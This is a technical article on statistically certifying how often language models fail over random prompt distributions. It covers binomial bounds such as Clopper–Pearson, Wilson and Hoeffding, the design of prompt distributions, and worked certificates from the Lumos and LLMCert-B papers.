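# Statistical certification of language model behavior over prompt distributions

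## Why language model verification turned from proofs to sampling

Statistical certification is a method for measuring how often a language model produces unacceptable output. A tester defines a distribution of prompts by writing a rule for generating them, draws prompts from it at random, runs the model on each one, and marks each response as acceptable or as a failure. The tester then uses these marks to compute a bound on the failure rate, the probability that a randomly drawn prompt yields a failure. The resulting statement is called a certificate, and a typical one might be "with 95% confidence, this model fails on at most 2% of prompts from this distribution."

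Statistical certification grew out of neural network verification, which has the more ambitious aim of proving that a network does not fail on any input in a given set. Researchers have produced such proofs for small networks but have not managed to extend them to the large models behind chatbots. Since 2024, some researchers, notably a group at the University of Illinois, have used sampling instead.

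### How a model answers a prompt

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. To write a response, the software around the model picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence, and runs the model on the longer sequence. It stops when it picks a special token that marks the end of a response, or when the text reaches a length limit.

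Because a language model picks each token at random, the same prompt can give different responses. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the prompt and the tokens before it (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025, *BEAVER*). If the three tokens of a short reply have probabilities 0.6, 0.5 and 0.9, the model gives that reply 27% of the time. The per-prompt failure probability is the chance that one fixed prompt yields a failure, and it equals the sum of the probabilities of all the responses that count as failures. A prompt that fails once in a thousand runs will usually look harmless to a tester who tries it five times, and Wadhwa and colleagues point out that two runs of the same evaluation can reach different conclusions about a model's safety. Some operators remove the randomness by always taking the most probable token,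 which makes the per-prompt failure probability either 0 or 1.

### Proofs about every input

A neural network verifier tries to prove that a network's output has a desired property for every input in a given set. This is worst-case verification, so a single bad input disproves the claim. The usual example is an image classifier that labels a photograph correctly. The set contains every image that differs from the photograph by no more than some small amount, and the property is that the label stays the same. The example matters because attackers can often flip the label with changes too small for a person to notice.

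Exact verifiers translate the network into a system of constraints and use a solver to search for an input that breaks the property. The answer is definite, but the amount of computation needed becomes very large. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) reported that nobody had shown an exact method to work on networks with more than about 100,000 activations (the intermediate numbers a network computes), and that even those networks had to be trained in a way that reduced what they could learn.

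Conservative verifiers give up some certainty for speed. Many go through the network layer by layer, computing at each one a region guaranteed to contain every value the inputs could produce there. The proof is complete if the final region contains only acceptable outputs. Otherwise, the verifier returns no verdict, even when the network is safe.

These regions lose precision when a verifier doesn't track how numbers depend on each other. For example, suppose a number x lies between −1 and 1, and the next layer computes x + (−x). The result is always 0, but a verifier that tracks only the range of each term gets −2 to 2. Better verifiers track some of the dependencies, but some imprecision remains and tends to grow with every later layer. In a large network, the final region can become so wide that it includes both good and bad outputs, which makes the verification inconclusive.

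### Randomized smoothing and quantitative verification

Randomized smoothing got round the size limit by changing the classifier. It runs any image classifier on many copies of an image with random noise added, and the resulting "smoothed" classifier returns the most common label. Other researchers had proposed this method as PixelDP shortly before Cohen and colleagues proved the tightest guarantee for it. Suppose the original classifier gives the winning label with probability at least p, where p is above one half, under noise of standard deviation σ. Then no change to the image of length less than σ·Φ⁻¹(p) can alter the smoothed label, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, this radius is about 1.16. Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label and 100,000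 more to estimate a lower bound on p. The guarantee still covers every change within the radius, but because it is estimated from a sample, it has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. The method needs no assumptions about the network's architecture, and it worked on full-resolution photographs from the ImageNet collection, where no other certified defence had.

Quantitative verification changed the question from whether a property always holds to how often it holds. Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications*, built NPAQ, a tool that estimates how many inputs have a given property, with a controllable error. It worked only on binarized networks, whose weights take just two values. Baluta, Chua and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*, removed that restriction by sampling.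 Their tool, PROVERO, takes a property, a probability distribution over inputs and a threshold, and decides whether the property holds for no more than that fraction of inputs. The user also chooses a margin above the threshold and an error probability. If the true fraction is at or below the threshold, or beyond the margin, PROVERO gives the right answer except with that error probability. Inside the margin, it may give either answer. PROVERO only has to run the network on independently drawn inputs, so it doesn't need access to the network's weights.

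Sampling needs many runs to give a precise answer. For a threshold of 10%, a margin of 0.1 percentage points and an error probability of 1%, simply running the network repeatedly and averaging the results takes more than 55 million runs. Baluta and colleagues estimated that this would take over 1,083 hours on a graphics processor for one large image network, and they designed PROVERO's tests to settle most cases with far fewer runs.

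They also answered the objection that only the distance to the nearest bad input matters, because an attacker needs just one. In smoothing, which takes a majority vote over noisy copies of an image, the vote goes wrong when bad inputs are common around the image, however near the closest one is. They added that the results of an attack-based evaluation may change when a stronger attack appears, and that for many applications it is enough to know that the chance of failure is small. Their example was a proposal that safety standards for self-driving cars should set maximum failure rates for the systems that recognise objects on the road.

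### Language models, and the reasons for sampling

Most of the published certificates for language models come from the group of Gagandeep Singh at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, who had earlier built worst-case verifiers. The first, *Certifying Knowledge Comprehension in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Jain and Singh, 2024), covers answers to questions about a supplied text. Researchers at Amazon co-wrote two later papers. *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2024) introduced LLMCert-B, a tool for comparing a model's responses across demographic groups. A joint Amazon–Illinois research centre and the US National Science Foundation funded that work. *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) covers dangerous replies in long conversations. Elsewhere, *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues,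 2025), from a team in Oxford and Vienna, offers guarantees about models that stray outside their intended subject, and *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues), from Exeter, adapts smoothing to changes of wording such as synonyms.

The LLMCert-B paper gives three reasons the group moved away from worst-case proofs. Existing verifiers need white-box access to a model's weights, which the companies that sell the most capable models do not release. The verifiers also lose so much precision on models this large that their results are inconclusive. The third reason would hold even if both problems were solved. Prompts are so varied, Chaudhary and colleagues write, that some will always produce a biased response, and published attacks already supply examples. The claim that a model never fails is therefore false and cannot be proved, and a verifier that finds a counterexample adds little to what was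 already known.

The next step is to ask how often a model fails instead of whether it ever fails, as Baluta and colleagues had done for image networks. Calculating that rate exactly is infeasible because Chaudhary and colleagues count roughly 10^10000 possible prompts of up to 2,000 tokens. Methods that prove bounds on the rate take a lot of computation and again need the weights. Sampling only requires sending prompts and reading the responses, so it works on closed models as well as open ones.

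Later papers from the same group gave further reasons. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025), which presents a programming language for describing prompt distributions, notes that new model designs now appear too quickly for anyone to build a special verifier for each. It also calls the properties that earlier verifiers handled, such as resistance to swapping words from a fixed list, toy specifications with little bearing on how people use chatbots. Wadhwa and colleagues observe that the older verifiers analyze networks that return one fixed output for each input, whereas a language model generates its response through a long series of random choices.

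Researchers who turned to sampling also complain that ordinary testing relies on fixed test sets, which cover a tiny fraction of possible prompts. In the *Lumos* paper, Chaudhary and colleagues call black-box statistical certification the strongest guarantee attainable for models in real use. They also state that major companies have already adopted it, citing one document, from Amazon.

Singh's group still uses one kind of proof. BEAVER, a tool built by Wadhwa and colleagues, works on models whose weights are available and takes one prompt at a time. It explores the possible responses starting from the most probable, and keeps running totals of the probability of confirmed acceptable responses and confirmed failures. The unexplored probability is the gap between its lower and upper bounds, which hold with certainty. To cover many prompts, however, Wadhwa and colleagues draw prompts at random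 and compute a confidence interval, as the rest of the group does.

### The parts of a certificate

Every certificate of this type combines a prompt distribution, a checker and a bound. The prompt distribution assigns a probability to every prompt the certificate covers. A program called the sampler draws prompts that are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each comes from this same distribution and no draw affects another. The checker decides whether a response is a failure, and may be a simple rule, a trained classifier, another language model or a person. The bound is a limit on the failure rate, computed from the checker's decisions at a stated confidence level.

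Chaudhary and colleagues write the quantity behind their bias certificates as

C(Δ, D, L) = Pr over P ∼ Δ of [ D(L(P₁), …, L(Pₛ)) = 0 ].

Here Δ is the distribution, L is the model and D is the checker, which returns 0 when it finds no bias. Each draw P is a set of prompts P₁ to Pₛ that differ only in the demographic group they mention, because detecting bias requires comparing the responses. The formula gives the probability of success, so the failure rate is one minus that probability.

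In an invented example, a pharmacy runs a chatbot that must never state a dose for a prescription medicine. The tester lists 40 medicines, 25 ways of asking about a dose and 20 opening sentences, some friendly and some pushy. The sampler picks one of each at random and joins them into a prompt, so the distribution covers 20,000 equally likely prompts. The checker is a short program that flags any response with a number followed by a unit such as "mg". The tester draws 300 prompts and runs the chatbot once on each, and the checker flags none of the responses.

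Even if all 300 responses are clean, the true failure rate could be above zero, so the tester calculates an upper bound on it. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of 300 clean responses in a row would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9%, and it would be smaller for any higher rate. The tester can therefore state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1%. This means that if many testers repeated the whole procedure with fresh prompts, at least 95% of them would get a bound at or above the true failure rate. Had the checker flagged three responses, the same reasoning would give a bound of about 2.6%. The Illinois group computes its bounds with the Clopper–Pearson interval, a 1934 method that handles any number of failures.

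The 1% in the pharmacy's certificate applies only to the 20,000 prompts, which don't include a customer asking in Welsh. It also counts only the failures that the checker detects, and this checker would pass a reply that recommends "two tablets", even though that is a dose. Because the rate is an average over prompts, 1% could mean that 200 of the prompts fail every time, or that each of the 20,000 fails once in a hundred runs. The tester can't tell which from one response to each sampled prompt.

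## Computing a bound on a failure rate from a sample

The pharmacy tester could compute a bound with a pocket calculator because the checker had flagged no failures. For samples that contain failures, the Clopper–Pearson method gives a bound using only the number of draws, the number of failures and a confidence level.

### From prompts to a count of failures

Suppose the sampler draws prompt x with probability Δ(x), and the model fails on x with per-prompt failure probability f(x). The failure rate p is the average of f over the distribution:

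p = Σ Δ(x) · f(x), summed over the support (every prompt with a probability above zero).

If the tester draws one prompt and collects one response, that draw fails with probability p. The tester makes n such draws, all independent, and counts the failures. Any particular sequence of k failures and n − k passes has probability p^k · (1 − p)^(n−k). The number of different sequences with exactly k failures is C(n, k), the number of ways to choose k things out of n. The count K therefore follows the binomial distribution:

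P(K = k) = C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n−k).

With 300 draws and a true rate of 1%, a tester sees exactly three failures 22.5% of the time.

### Inverting two tests

The tester knows k and n but not p. Clopper and Pearson's method checks every possible failure rate and rejects those too high to fit the data. For each rate, the tester computes the probability that a model with that rate would produce k failures or fewer, and rejects the rate if this probability is below α. Here α is the chance of error the tester will accept, which is 0.05 for a 95% bound.

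Take the pharmacy's 300 draws again, this time with three failures. A model with a true rate of 2% would produce three failures or fewer 14.9% of the time, so 2% stays in. At 3% the figure is only 2.0%, so 3% goes. The probability falls steadily as the candidate rate rises, and it passes 5% at a rate of 2.56%, which is the upper bound. In general, the upper bound U is the solution of

Σ C(n, i) · U^i · (1 − U)^(n−i) = α, summed over i from 0 to k.

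A lower bound comes from the opposite test, which rejects a candidate rate if k failures *or more* would be too unlikely. The bound solves the same equation with i running from k to n.

U has its stated confidence level because it falls below the true rate p with probability less than α. U is below p only when the tester has rejected p, which happens only when the observed count K is so low that, at rate p, a count of K or lower has probability under α. Let c be the largest such count. Then the bound is wrong exactly when K ≤ c, which has probability less than α by the choice of c. *SAFER* (2025), a method for filtering a language model's sampled answers, relies on the same guarantee for the upper endpoint.

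Software skips the search through candidate rates, because the binomial sums above equal areas under a beta distribution, a family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1 with two shape parameters a and b. Write B(c; a, b) for the point that has a share c of the curve's area to its left. Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, gives the two-sided interval as

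lower end = B(α/2; k, n − k + 1), upper end = B(1 − α/2; k + 1, n − k).

The lower end is 0 when k = 0, and the upper end is 1 when k = n.

### One-sided and two-sided bounds

The two-sided formula has α/2 where the equation for U has α, because a two-sided interval can be wrong at either end and the method allows each end half the total error probability. Each end of a 95% interval is therefore a 97.5% bound when taken alone. For three failures in 300 draws, the two-sided 95% interval runs from 0.21% to 2.89%, while the one-sided 95% upper bound is 2.56%.

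A tester who only wants to show that failures are rare needs only the upper bound and can assign all of α to it. The lower bound matters to someone who wants to show that a model fails often. Published work uses both one-sided and two-sided bounds, so anyone comparing two certificates has to check which kind each one reports.

LLMCert-B, the bias tool from the Illinois group, computes two-sided 95% intervals on the pass rate from 50 draws. If all 50 sets of responses pass, the lower bound solves L^50 = 0.025, so L = 0.025^(1/50), or about 0.929. Even a model that never produces a biased response cannot get a higher lower bound from 50 draws. A one-sided 95% bound from the same data would be 0.05^(1/50), or about 0.942.

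A single failure lowers the two-sided lower bound on the success rate from 0.929 to 0.894. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) shows such jumps in a plot of the interval for one fixed prompt as the number of responses grows. At a low temperature (which controls how randomly the model chooses tokens), there were no harmful responses and the lower bound on the harm rate was zero. At a higher temperature there were four, and the interval jumped each time one appeared.

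### Samples with no failures

With k = 0 the sum for U has only one term, and the equation becomes (1 − U)^n = α. The one-sided bound is

U = 1 − α^(1/n).

For α = 0.05 this is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996. Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) traces the formal version to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand on zero numerators.

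Solving the formula for n gives the number of clean draws needed for a target rate U, n ≥ ln α / ln(1 − U). A bound of 1% takes 299 clean draws, and a bound of 0.1% takes 2,995. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) gives the latter figure for an audit of false alarms in software that detects AI-written text. A bound of one in a million takes about 3 million. Each tenfold cut in the rate requires about ten times as many draws, so testers need other methods for very rare failures.

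The two-sided formula has 0.025 in place of 0.05, as in *Scoring What Matters* (2026), and needs 368 clean draws for 1%.

### Samples with some failures

Each failure in the sample increases the number of draws needed for a given bound. The table gives the smallest sample that supports a one-sided 95% bound at each rate. The last column gives the sample size needed under Hoeffding's inequality, a simpler method explained below, when the sample has no failures.

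| Rate to certify | No failures | 1 failure | 3 failures | Hoeffding, no failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 153 | 600 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 773 | 14,979 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 7,752 | about 1.5 million |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 47,437 | 77,535 | about 150 million |
| 1 in a million | about 3.0 million | about 4.7 million | about 7.8 million | about 1.5 trillion |

Lower confidence requires fewer runs. *CORE-RL* (2026), which certifies controllers trained by trial and error in simulation, uses 90% confidence that the failure rate is at most 5%. This requires 45 runs if none fail, 77 if one fails and 105 if two fail.

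The smallest sample that could certify a chatbot is often a poor choice, because a chatbot that meets the target will often fail the test. Suppose the tester wants to certify that the failure rate is below 1%, and the true rate is 0.5%. The chance that 299 draws contain no failures is only 22%. With 773 draws and up to three failures allowed, the chance of certification rises to 46%. Choosing n well requires a guess at the true rate. The tester must also fix n before starting, because adding draws after a bad result invalidates the calculation unless the method is designed to allow it.

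A sample with many failures can still give a useful bound if the allowed failure rate is high. *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) tabulates upper bounds at 90% confidence for a system that decides when a simpler model can safely replace a complex one. Ten unsafe cases out of 100 give a bound of 15.0%, which is below the system's limit of 20%. Ten out of 500 give a bound of 3.1%.

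### Why the method is conservative

The proof shows that the bound is wrong with probability at most α. The actual probability is usually lower because the number of failures must be a whole number. With 300 draws, the upper bound can be 0.99% (no failures) or 1.57% (one failure), but nothing in between.

If many testers each draw 300 prompts for the same model and compute a 95% upper bound on its failure rate, the share whose bound is too low depends on the true rate. Below 0.99%, no tester is wrong, because even a sample with no failures gives a bound of 0.99%. Just above 0.99%, every tester who saw no failures is wrong, and they make up 5% of the total. As the true rate rises further, fewer testers see no failures, and the share who are wrong falls to 0.9%. At 1.57%, the testers who saw one failure start to be wrong as well, and the share jumps back to 5%. No choice of interval can hold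 the share at exactly 5% for every true rate, as *Coverage-adjusted confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2012) points out, and the shortfall below 5% is greatest for rates near 0 and 1.

Thulin calculated that this caution makes a two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval about 1/n wider on average than the best approximate intervals. To reach an average width of 5 percentage points, it needs around 40 more draws than the Jeffreys interval, a Bayesian alternative, for any true rate between 5% and 95%. Some shorter intervals have the same guarantee, but one method can produce a 90% interval that extends outside the 95% interval for the same data, and another sometimes gives two separate pieces instead of one interval.

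### Other methods on the same data

Hoeffding's inequality, from 1963, bounds how far an average of independent results can stray from its expected value. The chance that the true rate exceeds the observed rate k/n by t or more is at most exp(−2nt²). Setting this equal to α gives

U = k/n + √(ln(1/α) / (2n)).

Hoeffding's bound, like Clopper–Pearson, holds for any sample size n and any true failure rate. It also works for graded scores between 0 and 1, which Clopper–Pearson cannot handle. It is loose for rare failures because the formula allows for the noisiest case, a failure rate near one half, and counts from a model that fails 1% of the time vary much less. If 300 draws contain no failures, Hoeffding's bound at 95% confidence is 7.1%, while Clopper–Pearson gives 0.99%.

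The Wilson interval approximates the binomial distribution by a normal curve. It keeps every candidate rate q for which the observed rate lies within z standard errors, and it computes the standard error from q itself, as √(q(1 − q)/n). The upper end is

U = [k + z²/2 + z · √(k(n − k)/n + z²/4)] / (n + z²),

with z = 1.645 for a one-sided 95% bound. The commoner normal approximation, known as the Wald interval, takes the standard error from the observed rate instead. With no failures the observed rate is 0, so its standard error is 0 and the interval shrinks to a single point. *Scoring What Matters* notes the same collapse for the ordinary bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data: if the data contain no failures, neither will any resample. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found that even with 100 questions, 95% intervals of the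 Wald type contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time.

A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, a probability distribution that describes beliefs about p before the test. A uniform prior treats all failure rates as equally likely. After k failures in n draws, the updated distribution, or posterior, is a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k + 1, and its 95th percentile serves as the upper bound. This is the bound that Clopper–Pearson would give if the tester had seen one more pass. The Jeffreys prior, which puts more weight near 0 and 1, gives the parameters k + ½ and n − k + ½ and a noticeably lower bound.

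One-sided 95% upper bounds for the pharmacy's 300 draws:

| Method | No failures | 3 failures | Error at most 5% for every true rate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.99% | 2.56% | Yes |
| Hoeffding | 7.1% | 8.1% | Yes |
| Wilson | 0.89% | 2.48% | No |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.99% | 2.56% | No, though very close here |
| Bayesian, Jeffreys prior | 0.64% | 2.33% | No |
| Wald | 0% | 1.94% | No |

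The Wilson and Jeffreys bounds can fail more often than the 5% that 95% confidence allows. If the true rate is 0.9%, a tester gets 300 clean draws 6.6% of the time, and the Wilson bound of 0.89% is then too low. If the true rate is 0.65%, a tester gets 300 clean draws 14% of the time, and the Jeffreys bound is then too low. The Bayesian bounds do have a different guarantee. If p were drawn from the prior, they would be right 95% of the time on average over the possible values of p.

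Statisticians disagree about whether correct coverage on average is good enough. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals for language model evaluations and call Clopper–Pearson too wide in practice. Their main simulation drew each model's true accuracy uniformly between 0 and 1, the same assumption that underlies their Bayesian interval, though they also tried other distributions. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, is more even-handed and lists Clopper–Pearson beside Wilson among the methods that beat the Wald interval.

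How often an approximate interval contains the true rate on average is a poor guide to whether it suits a certificate. Thulin reports the usual argument for averaging, which is that the worst errors occur near 0 and 1, where few people need an answer. But a model worth certifying has a failure rate close to 0. Thulin calculates that with 250 draws and a nominal 95% level, the two-sided Wilson interval contains the true rate as little as 93% of the time for some rates between 1% and 99%, and the Jeffreys interval as little as 88%. Even with 2,000 draws, neither reaches 94% for every rate in that range. *Locally correct confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2021) reports that one-sided Wilson intervals do even worse for values near 1, where a good model's pass rate lies.

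A tester could raise an approximate interval's nominal confidence until its worst-case coverage reaches 95%. In one of Thulin's examples, a Jeffreys interval adjusted this way needs 186 more draws than Clopper–Pearson for the same width. *Bias, variance, and confidence intervals for efficiency estimators in particle physics experiments* (2021) recommends Wilson for most practical work but accepts Clopper–Pearson where caution is essential. Chaudhary and colleagues chose Clopper–Pearson for LLMCert-B for that reason, and any certificate that claims *at least* 95% confidence has to use it or an equally strict method.

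### The number of possible prompts

The formulas for U depend only on n, k and α, so the number of possible prompts doesn't affect the bound. The pharmacy's distribution covers 20,000 prompts and LLMCert-B's prompt space has about 10^10000, but 300 draws with no failures give the same 0.99% bound in both cases. This is because each draw fails independently with the same probability, the sum of Δ(x) · f(x), however many terms that sum has.

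The size of the prompt set would matter only if the tester drew from a small set without repeating any prompt, and the bound would then be slightly tighter. Suppose 200 of the pharmacy's 20,000 prompts always fail and the rest never do. The chance that 300 draws miss all 200 is 4.9% with repeats allowed and 4.8% without.

### What the proof assumes

The proof also uses nothing about the model's architecture, about how failures spread over the prompts, or about n being large. It does need the following:

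- The sampler draws every prompt independently from the distribution that the certificate names.
- The model, its settings and any hidden instructions stay the same throughout, and each response uses fresh randomness, with no memory of earlier draws.
- The checker applies one fixed rule, which the tester has not adjusted after seeing the sample. If the checker is itself random, as a language model can be, it needs fresh randomness each time too.
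- The tester fixes n and α in advance and counts every draw. Quietly dropping the responses that timed out changes the quantity under test.

Independence is the easiest of these to violate in practice. *Two Conformal Constructions* warns that documents by the same author, or documents that grew out of the same prompt, can invalidate the binomial model. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) may have this problem. It describes a system that translates plain English into a formal engineering notation, and reports 604 successes in 604 trials, which gives a one-sided lower bound of 99.51% on the success rate. The trials pair prompts with four language models, and 604 is four times 151, so the models may have worked on the same 151 prompts. If they did, an easy prompt would tend to produce four successes. If the four results always agreed,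 the sample would hold only 151 independent draws, and the bound would drop to 98.0%.

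## Choosing and defining the prompt distribution

The binomial calculation works for any prompt distribution, including ones that look nothing like real conversations. The tester therefore has to choose a distribution worth knowing about and describe it exactly enough that someone else could draw prompts from it.

### Support, weights and sampler

An exact description of a prompt distribution gives its support (the prompts that can occur), its weights (the probability Δ(x) of each prompt x) and its sampler. In the pharmacy example, each of the 20,000 prompts in the support has a weight of 1/20,000.

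The failure rate depends on how the possible prompts are weighted. Suppose the chatbot always states a dose for one of the 40 medicines and never for the others. If all the medicines are equally likely, the failure rate is 2.5%. If the tester weights medicines by how often doctors prescribe them, and this one makes up 30% of prescriptions, the failure rate is 30%, even though the 20,000 prompts are the same. A weighting rule also needs a specified support, because "equal weight for every medicine" covers different prompts depending on which 40 medicines the tester listed.

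Mistakes in the sampler change the distribution without changing its description. For example, a medicine accidentally listed twice gets double weight. Chaudhary and colleagues allow any sampler for LLMCert-B as long as its draws are i.i.d., so two correct samplers for the same distribution are interchangeable. Sometimes the sampler is the only exact description of the distribution. If a language model rewords each prompt, nobody can list all the possible prompts or calculate their probabilities, so another tester would need the code, the rewording model and its settings to reproduce the distribution.

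### Ways of building a distribution

Templates are the simplest method. The tester writes a sentence with slots, and the sampler fills each slot from a list. The tester can then count the possible prompts, calculate the probability of each, and often get the correct answer along with the prompt. For example, one medical program by Chaudhary and colleagues generates questions about which drug treats one disease but is unsafe for people with another. It picks the drug first and then two diseases that fit, so the correct answer is already known. Template prompts lack many features of real ones, such as typing errors, irrelevant details and several requests at once. *Certifying Reading Comprehension in Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Jain and Singh, 2026) adds distracting passages and synonyms to make its prompts more realistic.

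Other distributions keep one request fixed and vary the text around it, as LLMCert-B does by putting random prefixes before a fixed set of prompts. The resulting failure rate measures how reliably the model handles that request when the wording changes, and the effect can be large. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, cites an experiment in which one model's accuracy varied by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning. Such a certificate covers no other request. The tester also has to check that each variation is still the same request, and Zhao warns that a numerical measure of text similarity cannot establish this.

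Graph walks are useful for generating coherent conversations or questions that need several linked facts. The tester builds a graph whose nodes are facts or questions and whose edges join related ones. The sampler starts at one node and moves along the edges. The distribution's support excludes anything missing from the graph, as well as conversations that jump between unrelated subjects.

A graph walk can also give conversations unequal probabilities even when every step chooses uniformly among the available options. Suppose there are four questions, A, B, C and D, and the only edges connect A to each of the others. The sampler picks the first question at random and then moves to a random neighbour. The conversation "B, then A" has probability 1/4, because B has only one neighbour, while "A, then B" has probability 1/4 × 1/3 = 1/12. Question A comes second with probability 3/4.

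A tester can also draw prompts from records of actual use, to match the operational profile, which is the distribution of inputs a system receives in use. The term comes from software engineering, and *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models. Zhao illustrates why the profile matters with an old study of nine large IBM software products. About a third of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. Fixing a hundred of these would prevent 0.02 failures a year, whereas fixing a single fault that appears every five years would prevent 0.2. Logs leave out requests that nobody has made yet and contain few examples of rare ones. Privacy rules may also prevent the tester from using some logs.

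### A Lumos program from graph to observation

Chaudhary and colleagues released Lumos in December 2025 so that testers could write all these kinds of distribution in one language. Every Lumos program represents the possible scenarios as a graph, draws a random part of it (a subgraph), turns this into a prompt, and records whether the response was acceptable. One of their programs checks whether a model that reads images would brake for a barrier in the rain:

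1. The program defines a graph with nodes for the car, a barrier, an empty road, clear weather and rain. Edges labelled "ahead" join the car to the barrier and to the empty road.
2. An opening instruction sets the error probability (0.05), the number of draws (200) and the method for computing the bound (Clopper–Pearson). The program then runs the remaining steps 200 times.
3. It picks either the barrier or the empty road at random and combines it with the car, the rain and the "ahead" edge to form a subgraph.
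4. It turns the subgraph into an instruction for Scenic, a language for describing road scenes, which works with a driving simulator to produce an image from the driver's viewpoint. The prompt consists of this image and a question about whether the vehicle needs to stop.
5. The correct answer is "yes" if the program picked the barrier and "no" otherwise. A checker compares the model's reply with this answer, and the program records 1 if they match and 0 if they don't.

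After 200 runs, Lumos computes an interval for the success rate from the recorded values.

The tester sets the weights through a separate function that gives each option a non-negative number, and Lumos divides these by their total. The printed braking program does not show the numbers, although they affect the result. For example, a model that answered "yes" to every image would pass as often as the barrier appeared. If the function gives every option zero, Lumos makes them all equally likely instead of reporting an error, so a faulty function could produce a distribution the tester did not intend.

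Lumos starts every run from the same program state with fresh random numbers, so nothing carries over from one run to the next. Choices within a run can still depend on each other. In a program for long conversations, the next question can depend on the model's last reply, because the whole conversation counts as one draw. Such a program will produce different conversations for each model being certified.

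Chaudhary and colleagues also require that outside tools, such as the simulator or a judge model, be stateless and immutable. A stateless tool keeps nothing from earlier runs, so a judge model has to start a new session each time and cannot reuse stored answers. An immutable tool always gives the same output, or the same distribution of outputs, for the same input. Updating the judge model halfway through the 200 runs would break this rule. Lumos cannot enforce either requirement. It checks only that a prompt tool returns the right type of output, so it would not detect a simulator that left the barrier out of the picture, and a model that correctly answered "no" would then fail.

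### Driving and privacy results

Chaudhary and colleagues certified two vision models, Llava-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B, on three driving questions in clear weather and in heavy rain. The models always took the most probable token. These are the 95% intervals for the success rate:

| Question | Llava, clear | Llava, rain | Qwen2-VL, clear | Qwen2-VL, rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a right turn possible? | 89–96% | 50–62% | 78–88% | 3–10% |
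| Does the vehicle need to stop? | 19–30% | 58–71% | 49–61% | 79–90% |
| Does a building block the route? | 58–73% | 48–63% | 76–88% | 81–91% |

Chaudhary and colleagues call Qwen2-VL's result for right turns in the rain a critical safety risk. But every scene in that distribution shows a clear turn, so the only possible failure is answering that the car can't turn. In the printed example, the model's answer is that the car shouldn't turn because visibility is poor. The distribution has no scene where turning would cause a crash, so the certificate doesn't cover that danger. Llava's result for stopping in clear weather is more worrying, and in one printed example its answer is that the road is clear when there is a barrier ahead. But the 19–30% combines two mistakes with very different consequences, driving towards a barrier and stopping on an empty road. To measure only the first mistake,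 a tester would put a barrier in every scene.

There is also a small inconsistency in the accuracy Chaudhary and colleagues report for Qwen2-VL on right turns in clear weather. They give it as 83.2%, but a percentage calculated from a count out of 200 must be a multiple of 0.5%.

The privacy certificates measure whether a model reveals someone's email address. Each certificate uses one unfinished text from the Enron collection of company emails, preceded by random instructions that press the model to complete an address. For each of 50 draws, BEAVER, the group's tool for exploring a model's possible responses, computed bounds on the probability of a reply without private data. Lumos then used the empirical Bernstein method, which works for values between 0 and 1, to combine these bounds. Averaged over ten certificates, the bounds on the probability of a safe reply were 39–90% for Llama-3.2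 (3B) and 52–76% for Qwen-3 (4B). Chaudhary and colleagues conclude, with 95% confidence, that Qwen-3 has at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information under adversarial prompts.

The 24% comes entirely from three of the ten texts. For those three, the upper bound on the safe rate was 20.9%, and for the other seven it was 100%. With 50 draws, 20.9% is the lowest upper bound the Bernstein method can give, so Qwen-3 must have been almost certain to reveal an address every time. The same three texts gave the same upper bounds without adversarial instructions, so the instructions contributed nothing to the 24%. Chaudhary and colleagues used the first ten texts in the collection instead of drawing them at random, and a different ten could have given a very different average. The 95% confidence applies to each certificate separately, not to the average of the ten.

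Chaudhary and colleagues also collected one ordinary response per prompt. The Clopper–Pearson interval for the safe rate was 94–99% for both models, which doesn't overlap with either BEAVER average. They explain that ordinary responses reflect only the model's default settings for choosing tokens, while BEAVER considers all possible responses. A certificate therefore has to state those settings as well as the prompt distribution.

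### A mixture of ordinary and hard prompts

Suppose a model fails on 0.1% of ordinary prompts and on 20% of hard ones. If a share w of all prompts are hard, the failure rate is

p = (1 − w) × 0.1% + w × 20%.

The same model has a failure rate p of about 0.3% when 1% of the prompts are hard and about 10% when half of them are. A tester who draws 300 prompts from the first distribution has a 41% chance of seeing no failures and certifying a rate of at most 0.99%. This bound is correct for the tester's distribution but about ten times too low for users half of whose prompts are hard.

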